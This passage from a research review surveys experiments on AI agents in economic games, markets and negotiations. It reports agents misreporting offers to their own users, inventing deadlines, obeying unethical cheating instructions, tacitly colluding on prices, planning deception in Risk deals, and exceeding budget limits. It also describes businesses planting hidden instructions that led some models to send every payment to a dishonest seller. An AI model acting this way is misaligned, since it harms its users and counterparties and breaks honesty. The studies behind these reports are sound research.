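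The agents with users also behaved worse. Pan and colleagues had another language model search the transcripts for problems such as false statements, invented deadlines and promises about matters outside the negotiation. Agents with users did these things to counterparties at roughly twice the rate of agents without users. One threatened to go to other buyers when there were none. In 14.3% of games, agents also mistreated their own users, for example by misreporting an offer or pressing them to decide quickly for no reason. Some of these cases look more like confusion than deceit, as when an agent said an offer had risen by $1,000 when it had risen by $200.

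The misconduct persisted when the user sent only neutral messages, and it was unrelated to how much the agents earned. The user's presence was enough to produce it, whereas the tougher bargaining depended on what the user asked for. Researchers would miss both changes if they tested an agent without a user, and would miss the misconduct if they looked only at the final deals.

### Instructions to cheat

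Principals may also want their agents to be dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* by having people instruct machine agents to perform tasks in which cheating paid. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people requested more cheating when they could choose the examples the machine learned from or set it a broad goal, instead of telling it explicitly what to do. This held whether people chose to delegate or had to.

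Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for language models and for human agents. People didn't always request more cheating from the models than from the human agents, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions than the human agents were. Explicit prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the models' compliance with such instructions but usually didn't eliminate it.

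A human agent's conscience thus gives the other side some protection, and these models gave less. Equal splits in a dictator game would be little reassurance to someone dealing with a model whose principal has asked it to do something dishonest. Vague instructions are a particular problem because a principal who says only "maximise profit" can benefit from cheating without asking for it.

### Fine-tuning on selfish and Kantian payoffs

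Instructions work only while they are in the prompt, and only for the choices they cover. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a preference it installs might also apply to choices the principal never thought of. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, first tried prompts that described GPT-4o as either self-interested or concerned with what would happen if everyone acted alike. Both prompts left it highly cooperative and fairly insensitive to payoffs. GPT-4o is from 2024, and the newer models Abels and colleagues tested followed their personas more closely.

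Lu and colleagues then created the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o that Chen and colleagues discuss in their proposal for regulation. Each version trained on 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each example included a worked calculation of the best strategy. The calculations assumed that other players behave as people did in an earlier experiment, where 33% cooperated as first movers, 28% returned cooperation and 11% cooperated after a defection.

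In one example, both players receive 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator receives 34 and the defector 90. A selfish second mover always defects, since 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. A selfish first mover has to consider the likely response:

- Cooperating earns 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 on average.
- Defecting earns 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 on average.

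The selfish player should therefore open by cooperating and then defect whenever it moves second.

The Kantian player gives half the weight to this kind of calculation and half to what it would earn if the other player used the same strategy. If both players cooperate first and return cooperation, each earns 81. If both cooperate first but exploit cooperation, the first mover earns 34 and the second earns 90, an average of 62. That average is 19 points below 81, a much larger difference than the 9 points a second mover can gain by defecting, so the Kantian player returns cooperation.

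Training had a large effect in the prisoner's dilemma. The original GPT-4o reciprocated cooperation 98% of the time, and the selfish version never did. The Kantian version reciprocated 89% of the time, but much less often under the set of payoffs where mutual cooperation paid least.

The selfish version was much less consistent in games it hadn't trained on. As the second mover in the trust game, a selfish player always keeps the money, but this version shared it 55% of the time. It also shared more often when keeping the money was worth 90 points than when it was worth 80, although a selfish player has more reason to keep the larger amount. As the responder in the ultimatum game, it always rejected an offer of 15 points, although a rejection left it with only 10. The original GPT-4o accepted that offer 54% of the time, so the selfish training made the model act less selfishly in this case.

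This may be because some of GPT-4o's inequality aversion survived the training. Keeping 90 points leaves the other player with 10, while keeping 80 leaves them with 20. Lu and colleagues estimated that the selfish version's guilt parameter fell from 0.61 to 0.22, against a target of zero. Its Kantian weight, which should also have been zero, rose from 0.05 to 0.17. The researchers suggest that the small training set or difficulty in estimating this weight may be responsible.

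A principal who wants a selfish player may not need to fine-tune a model. Without special training, two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same games and accepted low ultimatum offers.

### The pricing test

Lu and colleagues also had pairs of agents set prices for similar products over 300 rounds. Each product cost 1 to make. Sellers who competed fully would charge 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.93. One set of instructions stressed long-run profit, while another encouraged exploration and pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds when both sellers used the same version of the model.

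| Version | Instructions stressing long-run profit | Instructions mentioning undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Selfish | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Fine-tuning lowered prices, but the instructions affected prices at least as much. Changing the instructions moved the price by 0.20 to 0.31, while replacing the original model with the Kantian version moved it by 0.20 under one set of instructions and 0.09 under the other. These results come from only three runs for each combination of model and instructions, and they are milder than those Chen and colleagues report, in which GPT-4o's price sometimes exceeded the monopoly level.

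The formula used to train the Kantian version should have led it to charge high prices, though Lu and colleagues see its low prices as consistent with that training. If both sellers charge the same price, each earns the most at the monopoly price. A seller that gives weight to what would happen if its rival matched its price should charge more than a purely selfish one. The Kantian version charged less, and under the second set of instructions its price fell below the competitive price. It may have learned a broader idea of acting morally that includes customers, whom the formula leaves out. That would be good for customers, but a company that used the formula to predict its agent's prices would get them wrong.

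When a Kantian seller faced a selfish one under the long-run profit instructions, the Kantian seller settled on a price and rarely changed it. The selfish seller charged slightly less and earned more. As in the $40 sale, the principal would end up with less money because of the agent's scruples.

The researchers also asked the models about self-driving cars that must choose between their passengers and a larger number of pedestrians. The selfish version's stated willingness to buy a car that would save the most lives was 87.5 out of 100 when riding with a coworker but only 20 when riding with a family member, which looks like self-interest. But its willingness to buy a car that always protects its passengers was zero with a family member on board, which is hard to reconcile with a selfish objective.

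### Installing an attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster trained a much narrower preference into Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning it to choose between investment portfolios with a specified degree of risk aversion. For each pair, they calculated the odds at which a model with that degree of risk aversion should choose one portfolio over the other. They then trained the model to reduce the squared difference between its log odds and the target log odds.

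Buchanan and Foster chose two target coefficients of risk aversion, 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk, and 0.0045, which is more cautious. On pairs of portfolios that the models hadn't seen in training, the estimated coefficients were 0.000087 and 0.004560. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their standard errors put both just outside. The gaps between the targets and the estimates are small enough to make little practical difference.

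The earlier example of a safer portfolio with an 8% return and a riskier one with a 12% return shows the effect. Leaving position bias aside, the estimates imply that the original model would choose the riskier portfolio about 47% of the time, the more cautious fine-tuned version about 60% and the nearly risk-neutral version about 98%. The original model was more risk-averse according to the estimates, but its choices were so inconsistent that it would pick between these two portfolios almost at random.

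Fine-tuning also nearly removed the bias towards one position. On the check with two identical portfolios, the score rose from 0.836 to 0.994 for the nearly risk-neutral version and 0.987 for the cautious one. Adding an irrelevant third option still caused problems, and the cautious version's score on that check fell from 0.920 to 0.800.

This is the best evidence that a principal can install a chosen preference, but the model was tested on new pairs of portfolios, the same kind of question it was trained on. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether a measured preference persists when a model reasons at length or makes decisions other than choosing portfolios. The selfish GPT-4o's behaviour in the trust game is a reason for doubt. A preference trained on many examples of one task may be very reliable on that task but only partly affect behaviour on others. Training an agent for profit can also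 make it less honest.

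## How AI agents behave in markets

In a two-player game, each player's choice directly affects what both players get. A market price depends on the choices of many traders, and usually none of them controls it. If traders make different mistakes, the mistakes may largely cancel out, but a small tendency they all share can move the price a long way. So agents that each behave roughly like a person can still produce a market unlike a human one, particularly if many of them run on the same model.

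### Forecasting a price that depends on the forecasts

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated a laboratory experiment in which six people forecast the price of a good for 50 periods. More accurate forecasts earned more money. The average forecast, *F*, then determined the actual price, apart from a small random amount:

- With positive feedback, the price was (20/21)(*F* + 3). This resembles a stock market, where people who expect a rise buy shares and push the price up.
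- With negative feedback, the price was (20/21)(123 − *F*). This resembles farming, where growers who expect a high price plant more and so bring the price down.

The equilibrium price is 60 in both markets, because a forecast of 60 produces a price of 60.

Under these formulas, a small bias can move the price a lot if all the forecasters share it and feedback is positive. Suppose all six forecasters predict the last price plus 1. With positive feedback, the price climbs to 80. If three add 1 and three subtract 1, it settles at 60. With negative feedback, the shared bias only moves the final price to about 59.5. Testing the forecasters one at a time would find a bias of the same size in every case.

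Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in spring 2024, so the results describe old models. With negative feedback, people reached the equilibrium within about ten periods, while GPT-4 took 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 took about 25. With positive feedback, human prices often swung widely and sometimes never settled. GPT-3.5's prices also formed large bubbles, which took longer to reverse than the human ones, while GPT-4's prices soon settled slightly above 60.

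The models also reproduced the main difference between how people forecast with positive and negative feedback. People expected about two thirds of the latest price change to continue when feedback was positive, and ignored the change when it was negative. GPT-4 was close to people on this measure, and GPT-3.5 followed trends more strongly than people did.

The models matched people less closely in the details. Their forecasting rules varied less than people's. GPT-4's markets also converged only when it could see its own reasoning from at least three previous periods. With only one, they failed to converge, even though it still had the full price history. The paper is inconsistent about how far the models repeated the last price under negative feedback. Its results section describes all of them as doing so, but its discussion says they did so less than people.

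One price bubble among GPT-3.5 agents stopped growing when a single agent cut its forecast by 2.5, even though it had just written that it expected the price to rise further. The researchers attribute the cut to randomness in the model's output.

Games of sharing and trust would have done little to predict these results. A forecaster's pay depends only on accuracy, so the weight a model gives to other people's payoffs makes no difference. Rock-paper-scissors is a closer comparison because it tests whether a player can anticipate others. This is an inference, since Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues didn't run any of these games on their agents.

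### How a double auction works

In a double auction, buyers announce bids and sellers announce asks, and a trade takes place when a bid and an ask meet. Most large stock exchanges work this way. Suppose four people want to trade one item each, and each knows only their own reservation price:

| Trader | Reservation price |
|---|---|
| Buyer A | Pays up to $9 |
| Buyer B | Pays up to $5 |
| Seller C | Accepts $3 or more |
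| Seller D | Accepts $7 or more |

At the equilibrium price, buyers want as many items as sellers offer. At $4, both buyers want one but only C will sell. At $8, both sellers will sell but only A will buy. At any price between $5 and $7, A is the only buyer and C is the only seller, so the equilibrium price lies in that range. A trade between them creates a surplus of $9 − $3 = $6, the most this market can produce.

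The auction can find that trade without anyone knowing the others' reservation prices:

1. B bids $4, which becomes the best bid.
2. D asks for $8, which becomes the best ask.
3. C asks for $6 and replaces D as the cheapest seller.
4. A accepts C's ask, and they trade at $6.

B and D can't agree on a price, so trading stops. Efficiency, the surplus the traders achieve as a share of the maximum, is 100%.

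If C had accepted B's bid of $4 instead, that trade would have created a surplus of $2. A could then have bought from D at $8, adding another $2 of surplus. The total would have been $4, an efficiency of 67%, even with two trades instead of one. If A and C had both held out for a better price until time ran out, the surplus could have been zero.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro to repeat a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Smith showed that people trading under similar rules move close to the equilibrium within a few rounds.

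Each model was tested in ten markets, each with 11 buyers and 11 sellers all running that model. Reservation prices ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, so the equilibrium was six trades at $2.00, with a total surplus of $7.50. Each market had five rounds. Up to 300 times per round, the software picked a trader at random and let it post an offer, which had to improve on the best one on its side of the market. Each agent was given its own reservation price and the history of offers, and was told to maximise profit.

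The table shows averages for the first and last rounds. Price spread is the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Price | Price spread | Trades | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | $1.80, then $2.03 | 11.8%, then 3.5% | 5, then 6 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.33, then $2.13 | 27.6%, then 11.7% | 5.5, then 6.2 | 79%, then 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.94, then $2.24 | 24.7%, then 28.1% | 5.4, then 4.1 | 83%, then 72% |
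| GPT-5.4 | $2.00, then $1.82 | 20.1%, then 15.6% | 2.6, then 3.5 | 47%, then 67% |

None of the models fully converged. GPT-5.4 mini came closest, but its prices in the last round were still about as spread out as people's had been in the first. GPT-5.4 did worst. In its fourth round, efficiency fell to 36%, so the traders missed out on about $4.80 of the available $7.50.

Struski and colleagues conclude that human markets allocate goods more efficiently. They base this on people's prices being closer to the equilibrium, but give no efficiency figure for Smith's traders. The human figures also appear to come from a single session.

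### Why the auctions stalled

Most of the agents' offers improved on the previous one by a single cent. That makes sense for one trader, who becomes first in line while giving up almost nothing. When everyone does it, closing a gap of $1 between the best bid and the best ask takes 100 offers, a third of the round. GPT-5.4 rarely accepted an offer until the gap had almost disappeared, and many rounds therefore ended before profitable trades took place. Gemini typically accepted when the gap was about 50 cents.

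Struski and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might have made more trades in a longer round. They argue that slow convergence is still a problem because goods go to the wrong people or stay unsold in the meantime.

GPT-5.4 mini made larger price concessions as a buyer than as a seller. When it undercut the best ask, it did so by one cent over 90% of the time, but when it raised the best bid, it did so by more than 25 cents nearly 40% of the time. The market rules were the same for both sides, so the difference must come from the model. It may also explain why GPT-5.4 mini's average price stayed above $2.00 in every round, since buyers who raise their bids in large steps would tend to overpay when sellers lower their asks in small ones. A company that tested this model only as a buyer would get the wrong idea of how it sells.

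The first offer in a GPT-5.4 market also affected the other side. Once one side had made an opening offer, traders on the other side nearly always opened at their own reservation price, which left them no profit if someone accepted. They did this even though the same model could haggle over a cent.

Struski and colleagues didn't test their models on simple games, so any comparison with games is an inference. GPT-5.4 cooperated in about half the rounds of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, which doesn't suggest that it would leave so many trades unmade. GPT-5 mini's very low offers in the ultimatum game are a better precedent, because there too the model risked losing a profitable deal for a slightly larger share. But GPT-5 mini is an older and smaller model, and in the auction the small GPT model did better than the large one.

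### Sellers that keep prices high

Prices can also end up too high because sellers avoid competing, which economists call tacit collusion if the sellers have no agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether pricing agents would collude this way without being told to. They revised the paper in August 2026, and a one-page abstract has appeared in the proceedings of a peer-reviewed conference.

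The market was essentially the one in which Lu and colleagues later tested their selfish and Kantian models, with two agents setting prices for rival firms over 300 periods. The agents saw both firms' past prices and their own sales and profits, and could write notes for their next turn, but they couldn't send each other messages. With a cost of 1 per item, a seller charging *p* against a rival charging *r* earns

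100(*p* − 1) × *e*^((2 − *p*)/0.25) / [*e*^((2 − *p*)/0.25) + *e*^((2 − *r*)/0.25) + 1]

The fraction is the seller's share of potential customers, some of whom buy from neither firm. If we allow only the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92, the formula gives a seller approximately these profits:

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.92 | 34 | 12 |
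| Seller charges 1.47 | 37 | 22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the sellers cooperate by charging 1.92, at their customers' expense.

Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two prompts, using GPT-4. Both prompts told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One repeated this goal, while the other added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the other prompt, prices were substantially higher, and the firms' profits came close to the monopoly maximum.

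Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits left the average price at 1.69, even though a seller who cares less about the future should be more willing to undercut a rival now. When agents with different prompts faced each other, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. A firm could therefore lose money if it alone chose the wording that leads to high prices.

The agents' notes suggest that one reason for the high prices was a wish to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned markets to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent set substantially higher prices than before. Agents also tended to respond to a rival's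 price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods, which can punish undercutting.

High prices alone are weaker evidence of collusion because, as Struski and colleagues point out, agents may fail to reach the competitive price even when they aren't colluding. Some of Fish and colleagues' agents charged more than the monopoly price, which reduces both firms' profits and looks more like a mistake than a strategy. The experiment with the replaced plans is better evidence that the agents were avoiding competition, although it doesn't show how much of the price increase this explains.

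A newer model, GPT-5.2, behaved similarly when the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026. They set it to reason at length and used the prompt that repeated the profit goal. The model's average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Its average profit was only about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, so high prices didn't always bring high profits.

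Play in the prisoner's dilemma would have predicted the direction of the GPT-4 result. In Mei and colleagues' study, an earlier version of the model nearly always opened by cooperating, and cooperative sellers charge high prices. The game would have been a less reliable guide to GPT-5.2, since Li and Shirado found that reasoning usually made models less cooperative. Fish and colleagues didn't compare their agents' prices with their choices in simple games, so these comparisons are inferences too.

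Agents can also avoid competition without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), sellers chose how much of several goods to supply and divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which agents communicated to collude. Andon Labs described the experiment in a post about Claude Opus 4.6, which was the most cooperative model in Affonso's prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation in that game may therefore be a warning sign for people buying from such agents.

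### Buyers that take the first offer

Competition between sellers also depends on buyers comparing their offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly by Microsoft researchers, in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. In the larger version, 100 customers choose among 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

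Each restaurant customer wants certain dishes and amenities, such as parking. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other order is worth nothing. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 gains $40 − $18 = $22 from a suitable order and loses $18 on an unsuitable one. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

When the software gave each agent the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible welfare. Welfare was lower when the agents had to search for themselves, but the commercial models still did better than a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored the amenities.

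When the number of search results rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely choosing the third. A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so the fall in welfare with longer lists is better evidence of harm. But if most buyers behave this way, a business gains more by replying quickly than by cutting its prices or improving its food. This may harm each customer only a little at first, yet remove sellers' reason to compete on price.

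Some models were also easy to mislead. Bansal and colleagues had businesses put false claims or hidden instructions in their descriptions. When given instructions to ignore competitors, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely resisted them.

The ultimatum game would have been a poor guide to how these buyers behaved. A responder sees one offer and has no reason to wait, so the game can't test whether an agent would look for a better one. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices, in which models favoured an option because of its position, seem more relevant, though the leading models in the simulated market favoured businesses that replied first and showed little bias towards those listed first. The two studies used different models, and neither tested whether one bias predicts the other.

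### Trials with real money

In the second phase of Anthropic's office shop, the company added a second AI agent as chief executive to supervise the AI shopkeeper and put pressure on it. The new agent set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the revenue completely. It also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

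Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. A second agent with different weaknesses might have caught more of the shopkeeper's mistakes. Requiring the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price worked better than adding the second agent.

Simple games might have given some warning of the original shopkeeper's generosity, since the model it ran on, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was generous and cooperative in Li and Shirado's games. Anthropic didn't test this link, and the shopkeeper may have given some of the discounts because it didn't know the costs. The dictator game also has only one way to give money away, so it couldn't have shown that banning discounts might lead to more refunds.

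Economic games would have been less useful for predicting other problems in the shop. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions to be bought months later, until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. Staff also tried to buy gold bars from the shop for less than their market value.

In Project Deal, the employee marketplace, differences in skill mattered as well as generosity. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but only one led to real exchanges of goods. According to TechWyse's *Anthropic's Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers*, every agent in two versions used Claude Opus 4.5, while in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

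VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus agents made about two more deals each than Haiku agents. They also earned $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, which are both more than a tenth of the average deal of about $21.50 in the real market. Opus's advantage in both deals and prices suggests skill more than selfishness, because a more selfish agent might be expected to get better prices but close fewer deals. However, the trial didn't measure either model's preferences in games. The people with the weaker agents didn't clearly notice their disadvantage.

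## How AI agents behave in negotiations

Unlike the ultimatum game, which allows a single offer, a negotiation lets the two sides make counteroffers over several rounds and argue, bluff and make promises in ordinary language. Each side usually has a private reservation price that the other has to guess, and either can walk away, perhaps to a better deal elsewhere.

Companies already use AI agents to negotiate, and *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) gives three examples. Walmart uses chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, the fashion retailer ASOS has used a bot called Nibble to haggle with customers, and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu has a bargaining agent that runs on a language model.

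### Bargaining when delay is costly

Fu and colleagues extended the ultimatum game to three stages. At the University of Osaka, 78 people bargained over 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4. Player 1 made an offer. Player 2 could accept it or make a counteroffer, which Player 1 could accept or answer with a final offer. Each extra stage multiplied Player 1's points by 0.6 and Player 2's by 0.4, so both lost points by waiting, but Player 2 lost a larger share.

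Two selfish players would reason backwards from the end:

1. In the third stage, Player 2 would accept almost nothing, so Player 1 would keep about 100 points.
2. In the second stage, the prospect of 100 points one stage later is worth 60 to Player 1. Player 2 therefore has to offer 60 and keeps 40.
3. In the first stage, the prospect of those 40 points is worth 16 to Player 2, so Player 1 offers 16.

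GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in 128 of 130 games. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4 also rejected 20 of the 130 opening offers it received. Its counteroffers gave the person 58 points on average and left GPT-5.4 with 42, which were worth 16.8 after the delay. In all 20 cases, it would have earned more by accepting the offer. A dislike of unequal splits could explain these rejections, as in the ultimatum game, but so could a failure to work out how much the delay would reduce its payoff.

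People accepted about 86% of GPT-5.4's offers of less than half and 85% of such offers from other people. In another version of the experiment, each participant's payment had a 50% chance of depending on an AI agent's earnings instead of their own. People then accepted 98% of GPT-5.4's low offers, presumably because a rejection could now hurt another participant. But they didn't offer GPT-5.4 significantly more. So an agent that bargains for a firm may receive slightly worse opening offers than a human negotiator would, even when people know that someone benefits from its earnings.

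### Trading coloured chips

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared people and language models in a game that was probably new to both. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. The software gives each player a private value for each of the other colours, chosen at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players know how the software chooses these values, but they don't know each other's.

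The players take turns proposing trades, such as four blue chips for three green ones, until each has made three proposals. The other two players decide simultaneously whether to accept each proposal. If both accept, the software picks one of them at random to make the trade. The players can't talk to one another, but they can see everyone's chips and all earlier proposals. At the end, each player earns the increase in the value of their chips.

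The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games with chips of two, three or four colours. They then gave the same chips and values to groups of three GPT-4o agents, three Gemini 1.5 Pro agents or three Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each value the other players might place on the chips. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, given the chance that someone will accept, and updates its probabilities based on the responses. For example, if a player refuses to give four red chips for two green ones worth $1 in total, the agent rules out the possibility that this player values red chips at less than $0.25 each.

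Qian and colleagues compared each group's surplus with the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off. In the three-colour version, GPT-4o achieved 62% of this maximum and people achieved 59%. Across all versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45% and the Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80%.

GPT-4o and people reached similar totals but made very different offers. People tended to request about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and many of their proposals would have earned them little or lost them money. The Bayesian agents requested more chips than they offered. The other players usually accepted GPT-4o's offers, rejected people's offers more often than GPT-4o's, and frequently rejected the Bayesian agents' offers.

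Such different offers can produce the same total. For example, suppose the proposer values blue chips at $0.20 each, the recipient values them at $0.90 each, and the proposer offers five blue chips for some number of green ones.

| Green chips requested | Proposer's gain | Recipient's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.00 | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| 5 | $1.50 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| 8 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $3.50 |

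The total doesn't change because green chips are worth the same to both players. Requesting two green chips resembles GPT-4o's style, five the human style and eight the Bayesian one. In a group where everyone is generous, each player gives money away as the proposer and gets some back as the recipient. A generous agent among tougher players would still give money away but get less back. This is a prediction, because Qian and colleagues never mixed different kinds of player. Someone who saw only the 62% and 59% figures would have no reason to suspect it.

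Qian and colleagues also found that GPT-4o traded so readily that it often committed its chips too early and missed later opportunities. In the paper's example, a player swaps nine red chips, worth $0.10 each to that player, for nine blue chips worth $0.30 each, and gains $1.80. On the next turn, another player offers ten blue chips for ten red ones. The first player would have gained $2.00 from that trade, but has only one red chip left.

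GPT-4o's generosity is consistent with how it played Li and Shirado's games. But some of the money-losing proposals could be mistakes about what the chips were worth, and there is no way to tell from the chip game which were mistakes and which were generous. Many of the people who played said they had tried to maximise profit and others said they had tried to be fair, but neither strategy correlated with what they earned.

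### Promises that nobody has to keep

The chip game leaves out conversation. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied negotiation in a simplified version of the board game *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each secretly aims to control two particular regions. Once per turn, a player can open a private chat with an opponent to propose a deal, such as a promise not to attack or an offer to send troops. The rules don't enforce these deals, and only one player can win.

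In 82 games, one person played against three AI agents. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with AI agents in the person's place. The agents came from a pool of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the strongest players.

| Measure | People | Average AI agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
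| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People bargained harder than the AI agents. They were clearly less likely to reach a deal and promised far fewer troops. The difference in counteroffers between people and the average agent narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

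O'Neill and colleagues write in their abstract that people were significantly less reliable partners than the AI agents, but their results support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap of about five percentage points between people and the average agent could easily have arisen by chance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed to deals the most often of the three, yet it won about as often as people did. Agreeing to a deal commits a player to little when they can break it later, and the agent's written reasoning showed an intent to deceive in 31% of its negotiations. A high rate of agreement can therefore be part of a competitive strategy, and it doesn't by itself show that an agent will be kind to its counterparty or negotiate weakly for its principal.

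The researchers also changed the agents' instructions and tested the agents from a larger set of starting positions. Unmodified agents won 22.2% of games from these positions. Agents that had to bargain more aggressively accepted 51.5% of deals outright, down from 68.5%, and won 30.9% of games. Telling agents to seek more troops from opponents also raised the win rate to 30.9%, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. Agents barred from negotiating won 12.3% of games.

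These gains came against AI opponents that kept the original instructions. Only one of the four players can win, so their average win rate couldn't rise if all four used the most successful prompt.

### Warm agents and dominant agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of how instructions affect agents. In a competition, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over a rental agreement, a job offer or the price of a chair. Every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, so systematic differences between them came from the prompts.

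The researchers used another language model to score how strongly each prompt encouraged warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs. Agents with warm prompts reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied. But they got less from the deals they reached, while dominant agents got more.

A more generous agent can still be better for the principal if a tougher one would lose too many deals, as in the $40 sale. In the rental and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on different issues, warm agents earned more overall because they reached agreement more often.

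Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. The results still show that one model can behave like a generous negotiator or a demanding one depending on its prompt. A dictator game with GPT-4o mini would have produced a single measurement for all 253 agents.

### Haggling over a price

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over real electronic devices, vehicles and properties for up to 30 rounds. Both agents knew the retail price. Only the buyer's agent knew the budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers estimated with GPT-4o. They tested nine models, all of which are now old. The strongest was OpenAI's o3.

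The person with the weaker agent got a worse deal. When both agents used DeepSeek-R1, buyers got an average discount of 6% off the retail price. The discount rose to between 11% and 17% when only the seller used one of three weaker models, and fell to between 3% and 5% when only the buyer did. A seller who paid $80 for an item with a retail price of $100 would make $14 after a 6% discount but only $3 after a 17% discount.

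Some agents also broke explicit limits. Zhu and colleagues instructed buyers to reject any price above their budget and sellers to reject any price below cost. To test whether agents would comply, they included budgets so low that no acceptable deal was possible.

| Model | Exceeded the budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
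| GPT-4o mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The two weakest models in the table broke the limits most often. But o3, the best negotiator overall, exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o mini. A model that gets good prices may therefore still be unsafe to trust with someone's bank account.

Other failures came from the conversation. Some buyers revealed a generous budget early, although they were instructed not to unless necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer sometimes paid more than the retail price. Buyers with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford, although they were instructed to get the lowest. Other buyers kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated a final price, until the 30 rounds ran out.

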